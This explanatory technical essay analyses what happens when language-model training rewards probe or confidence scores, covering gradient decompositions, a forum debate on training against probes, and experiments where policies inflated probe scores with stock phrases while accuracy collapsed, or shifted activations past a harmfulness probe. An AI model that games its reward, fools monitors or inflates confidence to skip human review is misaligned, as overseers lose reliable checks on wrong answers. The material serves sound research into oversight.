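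Let p be the probability of the assured style, which starts at 0.1, and let the adjustable weight u be its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The expected reward is 0.6(1 − p) + p, or 0.6 + 0.4p. The derivative of p with respect to u is p(1 − p), so the gradient on u is

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036.

The score-function term gives the same number. A small increase in u raises the log-probability of an assured answer at a rate of 0.9 and lowers that of a plain answer at a rate of 0.1. Weighted by reward and frequency, these rates sum to 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. The calculation uses the two scores only to determine which answers skip review, and a stop-gradient does not change the scores.

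With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, about 66 updates raise the share of answers in the assured style from 10% to 90%. Accuracy stays at 60% throughout, but the share of all answers that are both wrong and unreviewed grows from 4% to 36%. The mean score rises from 0.625 to 0.825 because training makes assured answers more common, and the probe overrated them from the start. Retesting the probe on a fixed set of texts would show no change, since training in this example doesn't alter how the network encodes either style.

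The calculation would be the same if the two scores came from a frozen copy or from another developer's model. Separate weights rule out direct pressure, but they don't affect indirect pressure:

| Where the score comes from | Can a derivative reach the policy through the score? | What the reward can still do if no derivative does |
|---|---|---|
| A number the policy writes | No, because training samples the number as text | Make particular confidence statements more likely |
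| A head or probe on the policy's activations | Yes, unless the program blocks it | Make highly scored outputs more likely, and change the activations for a given text as a side effect |
| A frozen copy of the policy | No, because its weights are fixed and it reads sampled text | Make highly scored outputs more likely |
| An independent verifier | No, for the same reason | Make highly scored outputs more likely |

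The gradient on u becomes zero when the reward depends on neither the score nor the review decision. If a program grades every answer against a known solution, both styles earn 0.6 and the gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0 = 0. Leaving the score out of the reward formula isn't enough if the reward still depends on the review decision, because that decision depends on the score. Removing the review decision also isn't enough if the reward still includes a bonus for high scores.

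Random audits reduce the pressure in proportion to the share of answers they cover. If auditors grade a quarter of the unreviewed answers and the rest still earn 1, an assured answer earns 0.9 on average and the gradient falls from 0.036 to 0.027. Larger penalties can make up for a low audit rate. If auditors check one unreviewed answer in ten and each wrong answer they find earns −9, a wrong unreviewed answer earns 1 nine times in ten and −9 once in ten, for an average of 0. A right one always earns 1. Every answer's average reward then equals its chance of being right, and the pressure towards the assured style disappears.

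This avoids the problem with the Brier penalty, which could not keep every report near the threshold honest at any finite weight. But the reward for a wrong unreviewed answer now has a standard deviation of 3, and this noise means training needs more samples to learn the same thing. The method also relies on the auditors being right and on the policy being unable to predict which answers they will check.

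### Earlier text and later activations

A reward without a pathwise term can still change a language model's activations, because the model takes the words it has already written as input. Its choice of words early in an output therefore affects its activations later on. The reward acts on outputs and leaves activations alone only when the text is fixed.

The policy-gradient formula accounts for this. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Schulman and colleagues prove a general rule for processes that mix sampled choices with computed steps: the gradient multiplies the derivative of each choice's log-probability by the sum of the losses that the choice influences. The computation between the choice and the loss need not be differentiable, or even known. So a sentence near the start of the reasoning gets credit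 for the score a probe assigns at the end.

Suppose the policy writes "I have checked each step" before 10% of its answers. The sentence doesn't make the answers more accurate, but it changes the activations at the final token enough to raise the probe's score from 0.6 to 0.85. This is equivalent to the case of the two styles, and the gradient in favour of the sentence is again 0.036. Training favours the activations that raise the score by favouring the text that produces them. Moving the probe to a token after the answer helps it assess the answer, but also lets the policy write more text before that token.

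The activations for a fixed text can change as well, because the weights that set the probabilities of tokens also compute the activations. To a first approximation, a small update changes the score of a text by the inner product of the update with ∇s for that text. Suppose the reward increases with the score, and the program updates on a single output y with learning rate η. The pathwise term then contributes

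η (∂R/∂s) ‖∇s(y)‖²

to the change in that output's score. This can't be negative, so direct pressure always pushes the score of the text up. The score-function term contributes

η A (∇s(y) · ∇log π(y)),

where A is the reward minus the baseline. The inner product can have either sign, so making an answer more likely may raise its score, lower it or leave it alone. A stop-gradient removes the systematic push but doesn't hold the score still. (How far it moves in practice is a question about representation drift, which a later section covers.)

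### The dispute on LessWrong

In 2026, users of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI, argued over whether this difference matters. In their example, a developer wants to use a deception probe to penalize outputs whose activations look deceptive, but the model might learn to deceive without setting off the probe. Some users call any training on such internal signals "the most forbidden technique", because it may ruin the tools people need to check the model afterwards.

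*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) objects to a blanket ban on training against probes, citing a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues that policy-gradient methods put no direct pressure on activations to fool a probe. The penalty changes how strongly an update favours or disfavours each sampled output, but the derivatives pass only through the log-probabilities of the tokens. Apart from side effects on the activations, the model can therefore evade the probe only by changing what it writes. The proof covers policy-gradient methods with a scalar reward, which include the reinforcement learning methods widely used for language models but not every possible one. The essay does not treat the result as a guarantee, because models have learned to fool monitors that read their written reasoning even though no gradient passes through those monitors.

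A critic on the forum replied that detaching the probe only slows the same optimization. Reinforcement learning is meant for problems without a usable gradient, and it still finds high-reward behaviour. Moving a probe from the loss to the reward makes optimization slower and noisier, but the best result for the model is still to deceive without being caught. The critic added that the policy is the whole neural network, including its internal representations, and that those representations and the model's outputs shape each other. Even a probe that missed only one deceptive output in 10,000 would give training something to reinforce. The critic conceded that if the probe were so good that training never sampled an output that got past it, reinforcement learning might be unable to reach a solution that differentiating through the probe would find.

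The other side answered that the two kinds of training fail in different ways. A probe in the reward encourages actions that don't set off the probe. It doesn't encourage the model to take the same actions with different activations. One user showed that these are separate things by rotating the network's internal coordinates. Each layer of a typical language model reads from a shared vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to that vector. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by the inverse of a matrix A, and every matrix that reads from it by A. The two changes cancel, so every layer receives the same information as before and every output keeps its probability, but the vectors in the stream are different. (Most networks also rescale the stream before each layer reads it. The argument then works for rotations, though not for every choice of A.)

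Rotating the stream can change a probe's score even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the stream has only two numbers and the probe reads the first, so that w is (1, 0) and b is 0. An activation vector of (2, 0) gives a total of 2 and a score of 0.88. After a quarter turn, the vector is (0, 2), so the total is 0 and the score is 0.5.

Turning the stream through a small angle leaves log π unchanged for every output, so the score-function term of the gradient has no component in that direction, however much reward a better score would bring. The pathwise term usually does have one, and would turn the stream towards the angle whose scores earn the most reward. Direct pressure would therefore make some changes that indirect pressure does not push for. The activations can still move under indirect pressure, because a real update changes many weights at once to change the outputs,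 and this can also shift the coordinates that a probe reads.

The critic's argument shows that, even with the estimator detached, any output that earns more because the estimator overrates it will become more common if training samples it. But the two kinds of training need not end in the same place. If every output the policy can write earns the same reward, the score-function term is zero and training with a detached estimator stops. Under a gradual review rule, the pathwise term would still raise scores.

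With a probe on a language model, the score-function and pathwise terms are two parts of one sum, so deleting the pathwise term changes the direction of training as well as its speed. If the reward instead depends on the weights only through a continuous sampled quantity, either method can often calculate the same gradient, and switching between them changes only the noise. Schulman and colleagues note that the score-function estimate then tends to be noisier. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* describes two such estimates, with the same average and different variance.

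The critic is right that speed still matters. In the two-styles calculation, if the assured style began at one answer in 10,000, the gradient on its log-odds would be 0.00004 instead of 0.036. At the same learning rate, it would take about 25,000 updates to reach one answer in ten, and then only 66 more to reach nine in ten. Practical training methods rescale rewards and updates, so these counts are not forecasts, but they show that speed depends heavily on how often the starting policy already writes something that the estimator overrates. A training run that sampled a million answers would include about 100 in a one-in-10,000 style.

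Real confidence estimators are less accurate than the critic's imaginary probe. The probe on EF-8B's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.76, so it ranked the wrong answer above the right one in about a quarter of pairs. Overrated answers are common enough that training doesn't have to search for them. It needs only a feature of the text that tends to accompany overrating and a reward that favors that feature.

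Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) discusses a structure that would avoid the problem. He suggests that the human brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. A reward can depend on what the brain believes, such as that a friend is suffering, but it directly trains only the desires. No gradient then trains the beliefs to mislead whatever reads them. Byrnes stresses that language models lack this separation. A frozen copy comes closer to it than a probe on the live network, since the reward never changes the copy's weights.

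Byrnes later added a correction that concedes part of the critic's argument. If a model happens on a deceptive plan that the tool doesn't detect, policy-gradient training will make the model repeat that plan more often, even though no gradient would have created it. A plan that only partly evades detection may also get slightly more reward, and training can then improve it step by step.

The review rule affects how easy those steps are. Under a hard threshold of 0.8, a phrase that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.7 doesn't change the reward, so training can only reinforce a change that raises the score all the way to 0.8. Under the rule in which answers skip review with probability s, the same phrase raises the average reward from 0.84 to 0.88. A gradual rule creates direct pressure to raise the score if the program keeps the derivative, and it rewards small steps towards a high score even if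 the program drops the derivative.

### When detaching does harm

A stop-gradient can reverse the effect of training that depends on the pathwise term. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, studied a small language model that reads a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Software acts on the most likely option if its probability is high enough and escalates the question otherwise, so this probability serves as the confidence score.

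In one experiment, Yuan had the model sample an option and rewarded it for the accuracy of the probability it had given that option. The reward was 1 − (r − p)², where p is the probability and r is 1 for a right option and 0 for a wrong one. The program treated the reward as a fixed number when computing the gradient. Suppose the right option has probability 0.5 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.2. The rewards are 0.75, 0.91 and 0.96, so the least likely wrong option gets the highest reward. It scores well because a low probability on a wrong option is a good forecast. But policy-gradient training makes options with high rewards more likely, which makes that forecast less accurate.

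The next table gives both parts of the gradient on each option's logit, the number that the network converts into the option's probability.

| Option | Probability | Reward | Score-function term | Pathwise term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.045 | +0.160 | +0.115 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.91 | +0.021 | −0.108 | −0.087 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.96 | +0.024 | −0.052 | −0.028 |

The full gradient favours the right option. Stopping the gradient leaves only the score-function term, which works against that option. Yuan proves that under this reward a wrong option never gets a lower reward than the right one, and that on average the stop-gradient update never raises the right option's logit. With only two options, all the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing.

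In a single training run, accuracy at rating the sentiment of film reviews fell from 0.636 to 0.111. Random guessing would have scored about 0.24 on that mix of five-level and three-level scales, so the model had learned to avoid the right answer. Accuracy on Yelp ratings fell from 0.505 to 0.044. The damage was greatest where the model was unsure. Accuracy at classifying users' requests, which had been 95.6%, fell by less than a percentage point. Yuan simulated the first update to see why. The program sampled four options for each question, and on nearly two-thirds of the training questions all four were the same, so those questions gave no training signal. The update lowered the right option's logit on 70.5% of the rating questions but on none of the yes-or-no questions.

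One remedy is to use the squared error as a loss and differentiate it through the probability, which keeps the pathwise term and drops the score-function term. Averaged over three runs, this gave an accuracy of 0.622 on the film reviews. A detached reward can also work if its score-function term alone moves the probabilities in the right direction. Rewarding the sampled option with r gave 0.623, and rewarding it with r − p gave 0.624. For the three options above, r − p is 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, and the average update from this reward reduces the squared error summed over all the options.

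These remedies differed in calibration. On four kinds of questions the model had not trained on, its mean calibration error was 0.152 before this training. Rewarding r alone raised it to 0.248, because that reward favours the right option regardless of how accurate the probability is. The error was 0.153 with r − p and 0.159 with the differentiated squared error. Rescaling the original model's probabilities gave a lower error than any of these, 0.121.

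The failure occurs only when the number in the reward is the probability of the choice that the reward reinforces. RLCR avoids it because the policy outputs its confidence separately from its answer, so a high reward makes that confidence output more likely without making a wrong answer more likely. CREDO avoids it by differentiating its squared error. Detaching every confidence score would leave CREDO's calibration loss with nothing to train. The stop-gradient belongs between the score and the task reward, while the gradient of the loss that trains the estimator to be accurate must still reach at least the estimator's weights.

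## What happens when a probe's score is rewarded

A reward that depends on a probe's score can favour text that the probe overrates, even with a stop-gradient in place. The damage depends on what the policy learns to write. Several experiments have used a probe's score as the training signal, and the results range from a collapse in accuracy to better behaviour with a probe that still works.

These experiments reward the score itself, which generally creates stronger pressure to raise it than a review threshold does. With a threshold of 0.8, raising a score from 0.85 to 0.99 gains nothing, and an answer that goes to review still has to be right to be rewarded. When the score is the reward, any increase in the score is rewarded, and being right adds nothing. A threshold can still reward a particular change more. In the two-styles example, moving from 0.6 to 0.85 gained 0.4 by skipping review,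 but would gain only 0.25 if the score were the reward. The experiments are therefore a better guide to what can go wrong than to how fast it would go wrong in a review system.

### A correctness probe as the reward

In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the player must use each of three or four given numbers exactly once in an expression that equals a target. If the numbers are 97, 11 and 46 and the target is 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. A program can check any answer exactly, so it is easy to see when a probe's score doesn't match the truth.

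In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used this puzzle to study the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They took a version already fine-tuned on worked solutions and trained it for 100 policy-gradient steps, with the exact check as the reward. Its success rate on a small test rose from 29% to 54%. They then fitted a linear probe to its activations at the token that closes the written reasoning, just before the answer. On 406 problems the model had not trained on, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.91 for a probe on the model before this training. A probe on a model three times the size reached 0.97.

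This probe looks excellent for selective review. Overall, 55% of the policy's answers were correct, but among the half with the highest probe scores, 98% were.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score as the reward. They kept running the exact check, but only to log its results. They did two runs, one starting from the policy that had trained on the exact check and the other from the earlier fine-tuned model.

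| Training step | First run, mean score | First run, accuracy | Second run, mean score | Second run, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The first run seemed to go well for about 30 steps. At step 20, the mean score was closer to the true accuracy than it had been at the start. The mean score then kept rising as accuracy fell, and ended at 0.991. Since no score can exceed 1, at most 4.5% of the answers can have scored below 0.8. An expert reviewing only those answers would have seen almost none of the run's output, although 68% of the answers were wrong.

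No gradient passed through the probe. It read the activations of a separate copy of the policy, which the program reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round, and the update treated the score as a plain number. Yeung and Ramaswamy write that the policy had "gradient access" to the probe, but they use the phrase for any influence the score has on the policy's updates, including through the reward. Detaching the probe did not prevent the collapse, which came entirely from the score-function term in the earlier decomposition.

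### A style that used to go with being right

To see what the policy had learned to write, Yeung and Ramaswamy scored 8,000 outputs from the policy trained on the exact check and 8,000 from the end of the second probe-rewarded run. The score, from 0 to 7, counted stock features of the reasoning, such as numbered steps, the word "therefore" and claims to have verified the result.

| | Trained on the exact check | Trained on the probe's score |
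|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% | 8% |
| Mean count of stock features | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Outputs with three or more | 15% | 100% |
| Correlation between the count and being right | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The probe had learned from outputs in which this style went with correct answers. Rewarding its score led every output to use the style, which made the style almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. In one output, the task was to reach 25 using 62, 58, 89 and 68, and the model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 84. The probe read a token before the answer, so the answer itself could not lower the score.

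The probe must have picked up more than style, because a correlation of 0.32 is much too weak to produce an AUROC of 0.98. It probably detected mostly real progress on the arithmetic. But the policy could raise the probe's score through style alone, which was easier than getting more sums right.

This account is based on correlations, since nobody added the phrases to a fixed text and measured the change in the score. It also describes only the second run, in which the policy learned to commit to one answer early. In the first run, the policy learned to write many answers in a row. Both runs reached a score of 0.99. If the policy found different ways to inflate the same probe's score in the two runs, removing one misleading feature from the probe's training data might not have been enough to prevent this.

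Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether training had changed the role of the probe's direction inside the network. They used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes and watching for a change in behaviour. They added a vector along w, the direction the probe reads, to the activations at the end of the reasoning, then let the policy write its answer. For comparison, they added a vector of the same size in a random direction.

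Before the probe-rewarded training, pushing along the probe's direction on 97 partly written solutions gave between 7 points less accuracy and 2 points more than pushing along a random direction, depending on the size of the push. The direction therefore predicted correct answers without producing them. After the first training run, a medium push along it gave 8 points more accuracy than a random push. A second direction, which also predicted correctness but had not been rewarded, gave 1.5 points less than a random push. The paper concludes that training had turned the rewarded direction into one that partly controls the policy's accuracy.

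That conclusion is weakly supported. With about 97 cases, the standard error of such a difference is roughly 6 points. Most of the gap came from the random push, which lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, while the push along the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%. With the largest push, the probe's direction did 5 points worse than the random one. The evidence for the collapse in accuracy is much stronger than the evidence for a change in what the direction does.

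### Keeping the exact check in the reward

In one variant, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the result of the exact check, which was 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in a readable format, so a wrong answer could never receive a reward above 0.1. Accuracy did not collapse. The policy's first answers were right 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% with the check alone, though this gain was not statistically significant when they counted one output per problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, similarly recommends giving extra rewards for good behaviour only when the answer is correct.

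The product protects accuracy much better than it protects the confidence score. Suppose again that the plain and assured styles are both right 60% of the time, with scores of 0.6 and 0.85. Under the product, a plain answer earns an average of 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or 0.38, and an assured one earns 0.54, so training still favours the assured style and inflates the score. The product does rule out giving up a lot of accuracy for a higher score, since a style that was right 8% of the time and scored 0.99 would earn only 0.17. Yeung and Ramaswamy measured accuracy and the number of answers per output after this training, but not whether the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones.

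The other variant used the probe only to select outputs for training. The policy generated eight outputs per problem, the update used the four with the highest probe scores, and the exact check supplied the reward. A wrong answer that the probe overrates is likely to be among those four, but the check then gives it a low reward, so training counteracts the probe's mistakes instead of reinforcing them. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain, but the selection halved the average number of answers per output, from 1.83 to 0.91.

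(A third design would subtract the scores of the other samples from each output's reward, as the baseline. This would not change which outputs earn the most on average, so it should be safe in theory. They did not run it.)

All of these variants need reliable verdicts during training. Even choosing by score requires verdicts for half the outputs, which is far more than an expert would check in a system meant to save labour.

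### Probes that read a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) reports better results with a larger model and a different task. The researchers wanted to reduce hallucinations, or false claims, in Gemma-3-12B's long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web to label the claims in Gemma's answers, and also graded Gemma's attempts to correct false ones. Using Gemini as the grader throughout training would have cost about 90 times as much as using probes, so the researchers trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts.

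During training, the policy writes a long answer, and two probes find the factual claims in it and flag those that look false. The policy then receives each flagged claim in a separate prompt and has to keep, correct or retract it. Two more probes score the corrections and retractions. All four probes read a frozen copy of the starting model. The same copy, prompted as a judge, sets the reward to zero or below if the policy's text is unreadable or too vague. Otherwise, the reward comes from the probe's score.

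With the full system running, hallucinations fell by 58%. The next table breaks down the reduction by source. The counts are averages over three training runs, and the last row adjusts for true claims that the system wrongly changed.

| | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, writing without intervention | 15.8 | 10% |
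| With corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After subtracting the false claims that the insertions put right | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the 10% reduction comes from a change in how the policy writes without intervention. The number of claims per answer stayed at about 63, so this reduction is not the result of shorter answers with fewer claims. The other 48 points depend on probes that monitor the policy at run time and interrupt it. The largest part comes from correcting mistakes early in an answer, which stops later sentences from building on them. Much of this effect needs no training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own account of its researchers' work, reports that inserting corrections written by the untrained model gave a 24.9% reduction of this kind. Gemini also judged the final results, so any mistake it makes consistently would appear in both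 the training labels and the evaluation.

The probes remained usable after training. At a fixed threshold, the probes that flag false claims caught 62% of them in the starting model's answers and 61% in the trained policy's. The probes that supplied the reward faced a harder test, because training had favoured whatever they scored highly. Prasad and colleagues had the policy write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used these probes to pick one. The success rate was essentially the same whether the probes were run on the starting model's activations or the trained policy's.

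Equal success rates show that the activations had not moved away from the probes, but the scores may still have been less informative about the policy's new text than about the old. Using the scores to pick from 32 responses raised the share of correctly flagged claims that the model fixed or properly retracted from 17% to 31% in the starting model, but only from 52% to 55% in the trained policy. Perhaps the trained policy's responses had become so similar in what the probes score highly that picking among them made little difference.

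The reward also trained the policy to drop true claims that had been flagged by mistake, because it never gave credit for keeping a flagged claim. The starting model kept between 29% and 43% of these claims, depending on the run, while the trained policy kept almost none.

Some critics had objected to Goodfire's interest in training of this kind. Neel Nanda's *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) defends the research as potentially valuable for safety, but leaves open whether the method should be used on leading models. Goodfire attributes its success partly to the frozen copy, which no gradient could reach, and concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. But because the probes read that copy, the policy could raise its score only by changing its text. The result therefore depended on whether good corrections were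 easier to learn than text that merely scored like them. Prasad and colleagues conclude more cautiously that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this case, and that further training might change that.

### Differentiating through the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately differentiate through the probe. The model writes answers to harmful and ordinary requests, and the probe scores the activations for each answer. Training then pushes those activations towards the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The text of each answer stays fixed during the update, so this is direct pressure with no policy-gradient term. A second loss limits how far the model's responses to a separate set of ordinary prompts can move from those of the starting model.

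The researchers worked with two models that seldom refuse harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that had lost its refusal behaviour. They compared fixed probes with continuously updated ones. After each update to the model, a continuously updated probe trained further on the same 1,500 labelled texts, using the changed model's activations. They trained a third kind of probe from scratch after each update.

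The next table gives results for a single linear probe. Another model scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 on 40 new requests. The AUROC is for a new probe that the researchers fitted after training.

| Probe used in training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | AUROC of a new probe, Mistral | AUROC of a new probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
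| Fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

When the probe was fixed, its loss fell to zero but the models stayed harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted in the same direction across the probe's boundary, and the two groups were still easy to tell apart. The pathwise term predicts this systematic push. In a confidence estimator, the equivalent would be every score rising at once, so wrong answers would pass the review threshold until someone rescaled the scores. When the probes were updated, they followed the shift, and by the end some read a direction almost at right angles to their original one.

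A new probe worked about equally well in every row, so how well harm could be detected after training did not depend on whether behaviour had improved. The test texts were held-out examples from the dataset used to fit the probes, not the trained models' own answers. The models could still represent harm in text they were given, but a probe might not detect harm in what they write after training.

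The models' behaviour improved, but unevenly. At the selected checkpoints, the models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of requests. They often steered harmful requests towards something innocent, for example by answering a question about bombs with a harmless recipe. Other answers, especially Mistral's, broke down into repetition. The probe's loss penalizes harmful activations but doesn't specify what a good answer would be. The change was also easy to undo. After further training on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, the harmfulness of one of the Llama models rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama, which had conventional safety training, stayed at about 0.12.

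Honesty training gave more coherent answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B using probes for dishonesty, then tested it on 100 prompts that press a model to contradict what it says it believes. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one updated linear probe per layer, and to 75% with sixteen. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the best checkpoint. They also compared updated probes with fixed ones only for harmfulness, not for honesty. New probes still detected lies that the model had been told to tell, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. On the honesty test itself, their AUROC was only about 0.7, both before and after training.

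In a smaller study, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared two ways of using a toxicity probe to train a model with a billion parameters. In the first, the model wrote five replies to each prompt, and training made the reply with the lowest toxicity score more likely relative to the one with the highest. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98. In the second, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalizing the probe's toxicity score, with the penalty backpropagated through the probe. The penalty reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%, and the probe's AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.97 without the penalty. Refitting the probe brought its AUROC back to 0.97.

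Wehner and Fritz suggest that using the probe to choose between replies encourages the model to preserve the information the probe uses, while differentiating through the probe does not. But the two methods also had different training data and nearly opposite tasks, and each result comes from one run tested on 100 prompts. A simpler explanation is that the starting model wrote all the replies before training began. The probe never scored replies from the model as it changed, so training could not keep rewarding new text that the probe overrated.

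### Why the results differ

Whether a derivative passes through the probe doesn't predict which experiments went well.

| Experiment | Derivative through the probe | What the probe reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | No | A copy reloaded from the latest policy | Accuracy collapsed |
| Factual claims | No | A frozen copy of the starting model | Fewer false claims |
| Harmful requests, fixed probe | Yes | The model in training | Little improvement |
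| Harmful requests, updated probe | Yes | The model in training | Large improvement, with some broken text |
| Toxicity, replies chosen by probe | No | The starting model | Fewer toxic replies |

Detaching the probe changes what goes wrong. In Countdown, the policy's text changed until the probe overrated it. With the fixed harmfulness probe, the activations changed while the answers stayed much the same. A permanently frozen copy of the model would have kept the activations from changing, but it probably wouldn't have fixed the problem in Countdown, where the misleading style was in the text.

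A better candidate explanation is how easily the policy could earn a high score honestly. The Countdown policy, with half a billion parameters and 57% accuracy, could not do many of the sums, but it could write "therefore" whenever that raised its score. In *Features as Rewards*, retracting a doubtful claim was easy and acceptable. In the first 60 updates, the share of correctly flagged claims that the policy properly retracted rose from 13% to 50%, while the share of successful corrections fell from 4% to 3%. Prasad and colleagues had planned for this shift towards retractions with an automatic adjustment that lowered the reward for them when they became too common. By the end, the share of successful corrections had risen to 17%.

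This explanation fits the results, though no experiment varied only the difficulty of raising the score honestly. If it is right, confidence scores are particularly risky to reward. The honest way to raise a confidence score is to be right more often, but on questions the policy can't yet answer, inflating the score may be the only way to gain reward, and those are the questions an expert most needs to see.

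The probes' training data also differed. Only a minority of the wrong answers in the Countdown probe's data were written in the style that misled it. By Yeung and Ramaswamy's count, one in eight of the ordinary policy's wrong answers had three or more of the stock features, while outputs at the end of the second run averaged more than four. They think the style misled the probe because its data had no wrong answers written that way, which is too strong given their own count. The probe for corrections in *Features as Rewards* was trained on about 490,000 graded attempts, nearly three-quarters of which had failed to fix the error. Good and bad attempts came from the same model and the same prompt, so the form of a correction was a weaker clue to whether it was right.

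A designer can deliberately add misleading examples to the data used to fit the probe. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes probes fitted to responses from an untrained model and from three training runs in which the model had already learned to earn reward without doing the task. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest rewriting right and wrong solutions in the same neutral prose before fitting the probe, but did not try it.

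Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting model may also matter. A common limit subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from a reference model's. The Countdown runs gave this penalty a weight of 0.001. The final divergence logged in the first run was 0.37, so the penalty was about 0.0004, while the score had risen by 0.54. Prasad and colleagues used a weight of 0.02 but replaced the reference model with the current policy every 192 updates, so the policy could keep moving away from its starting point. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments with deception probes, in which evasion was common under a weak KL limit and honesty appeared when both the limit and the probe's penalty were strong enough.

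A limit can't explain everything, because the same models were trained under the same limit with both the fixed and the updated harmfulness probes. That limit applied only to ordinary exchanges, so it did little to restrict how the models encoded harmful ones. A limit strong enough to prevent every distortion would presumably also prevent much of the learning.

Training length alone is a poor explanation for which runs failed. The successful factual-claims run lasted 360 updates, while the Countdown collapse took fewer than 100 and the fixed harmfulness probe failed within 50. These counts aren't directly comparable, though, because the Countdown runs used a learning rate ten times higher. Length matters more within a single run. At step 20 of the first Countdown run, the probe was well calibrated and accuracy had risen slightly, so a short trial provides little evidence about whether an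 estimator will remain reliable in a longer one.

Of these explanations, refitting has the strongest evidence, because the harmfulness experiments varied the probe's updates while keeping the model, the labelled texts and the limit the same. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes can fall to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, so refitting is often necessary anyway. It took little work in the harmfulness experiments, because the researchers labelled no new text and only recomputed the activations for the old examples.

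That kind of refitting corrects for a change in how the network encodes a given text. It would not have corrected the Countdown probe, because polished style was still associated with correct answers in the old examples. The probe needed labels for the policy's current outputs. At the end of the second run, about eight of ten randomly audited answers would have been wrong, even though the mean score was 0.99. Every output in that run had the polished style, so a probe refitted to enough of these labels could no longer have used the presence of that style to tell right answers from wrong ones.

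## How the estimator's inputs change without any reward for changing them

Grading every training answer against a known solution, regardless of the estimator's score, removes the policy's reward for manipulating the estimator. But training on the task still changes the weights that compute the estimator's input activations, so a probe fitted to the old activations may score the new ones inaccurately.

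### Removing the incentive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show how to remove an incentive of this kind. They call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The preferences of a news recommender's users are an example. The recommender can get more clicks by finding articles that users like or by making their tastes more predictable. Nobody can say exactly which tastes users ought to have, so the designer can't reward the right ones.

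A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Here, the agent's action has one arrow to the ordinary results of its work and another to the delicate variable, and both have arrows to the reward. The agent can have an incentive to control the delicate variable only if a path of arrows runs from its action through that variable to the reward. A path-specific objective removes this path from the reward calculation by replacing the variable's actual value with one that does not depend on the agent's action, such as the value it would have had under a trusted default policy.

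In one test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent barges the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so barging gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

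In selective review, the confidence score is the delicate variable. The policy's answer affects the score, which affects the reward through the review decision. A stop-gradient does not cut this path, because the reward still depends on the score of the policy's own answer. A path-specific objective would use a score that this answer can't affect, such as the score of a separate answer by the starting policy to the same question.

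Take the earlier example of two styles, each right 60% of the time, where the starting policy used the assured style for 10% of its answers and only those answers skipped review. If a separate answer from the starting policy settles the review decision during training, every new answer has a 10% chance of skipping review, whatever its style. Both styles then earn an average of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the pressure towards the assured style disappears. A right answer still earns 1 and a wrong one 0.1 on average, so most of the incentive to be right remains. (This is easy because each answer is a single step. Over many steps, the designer would usually have to simulate what the default policy would have done.)

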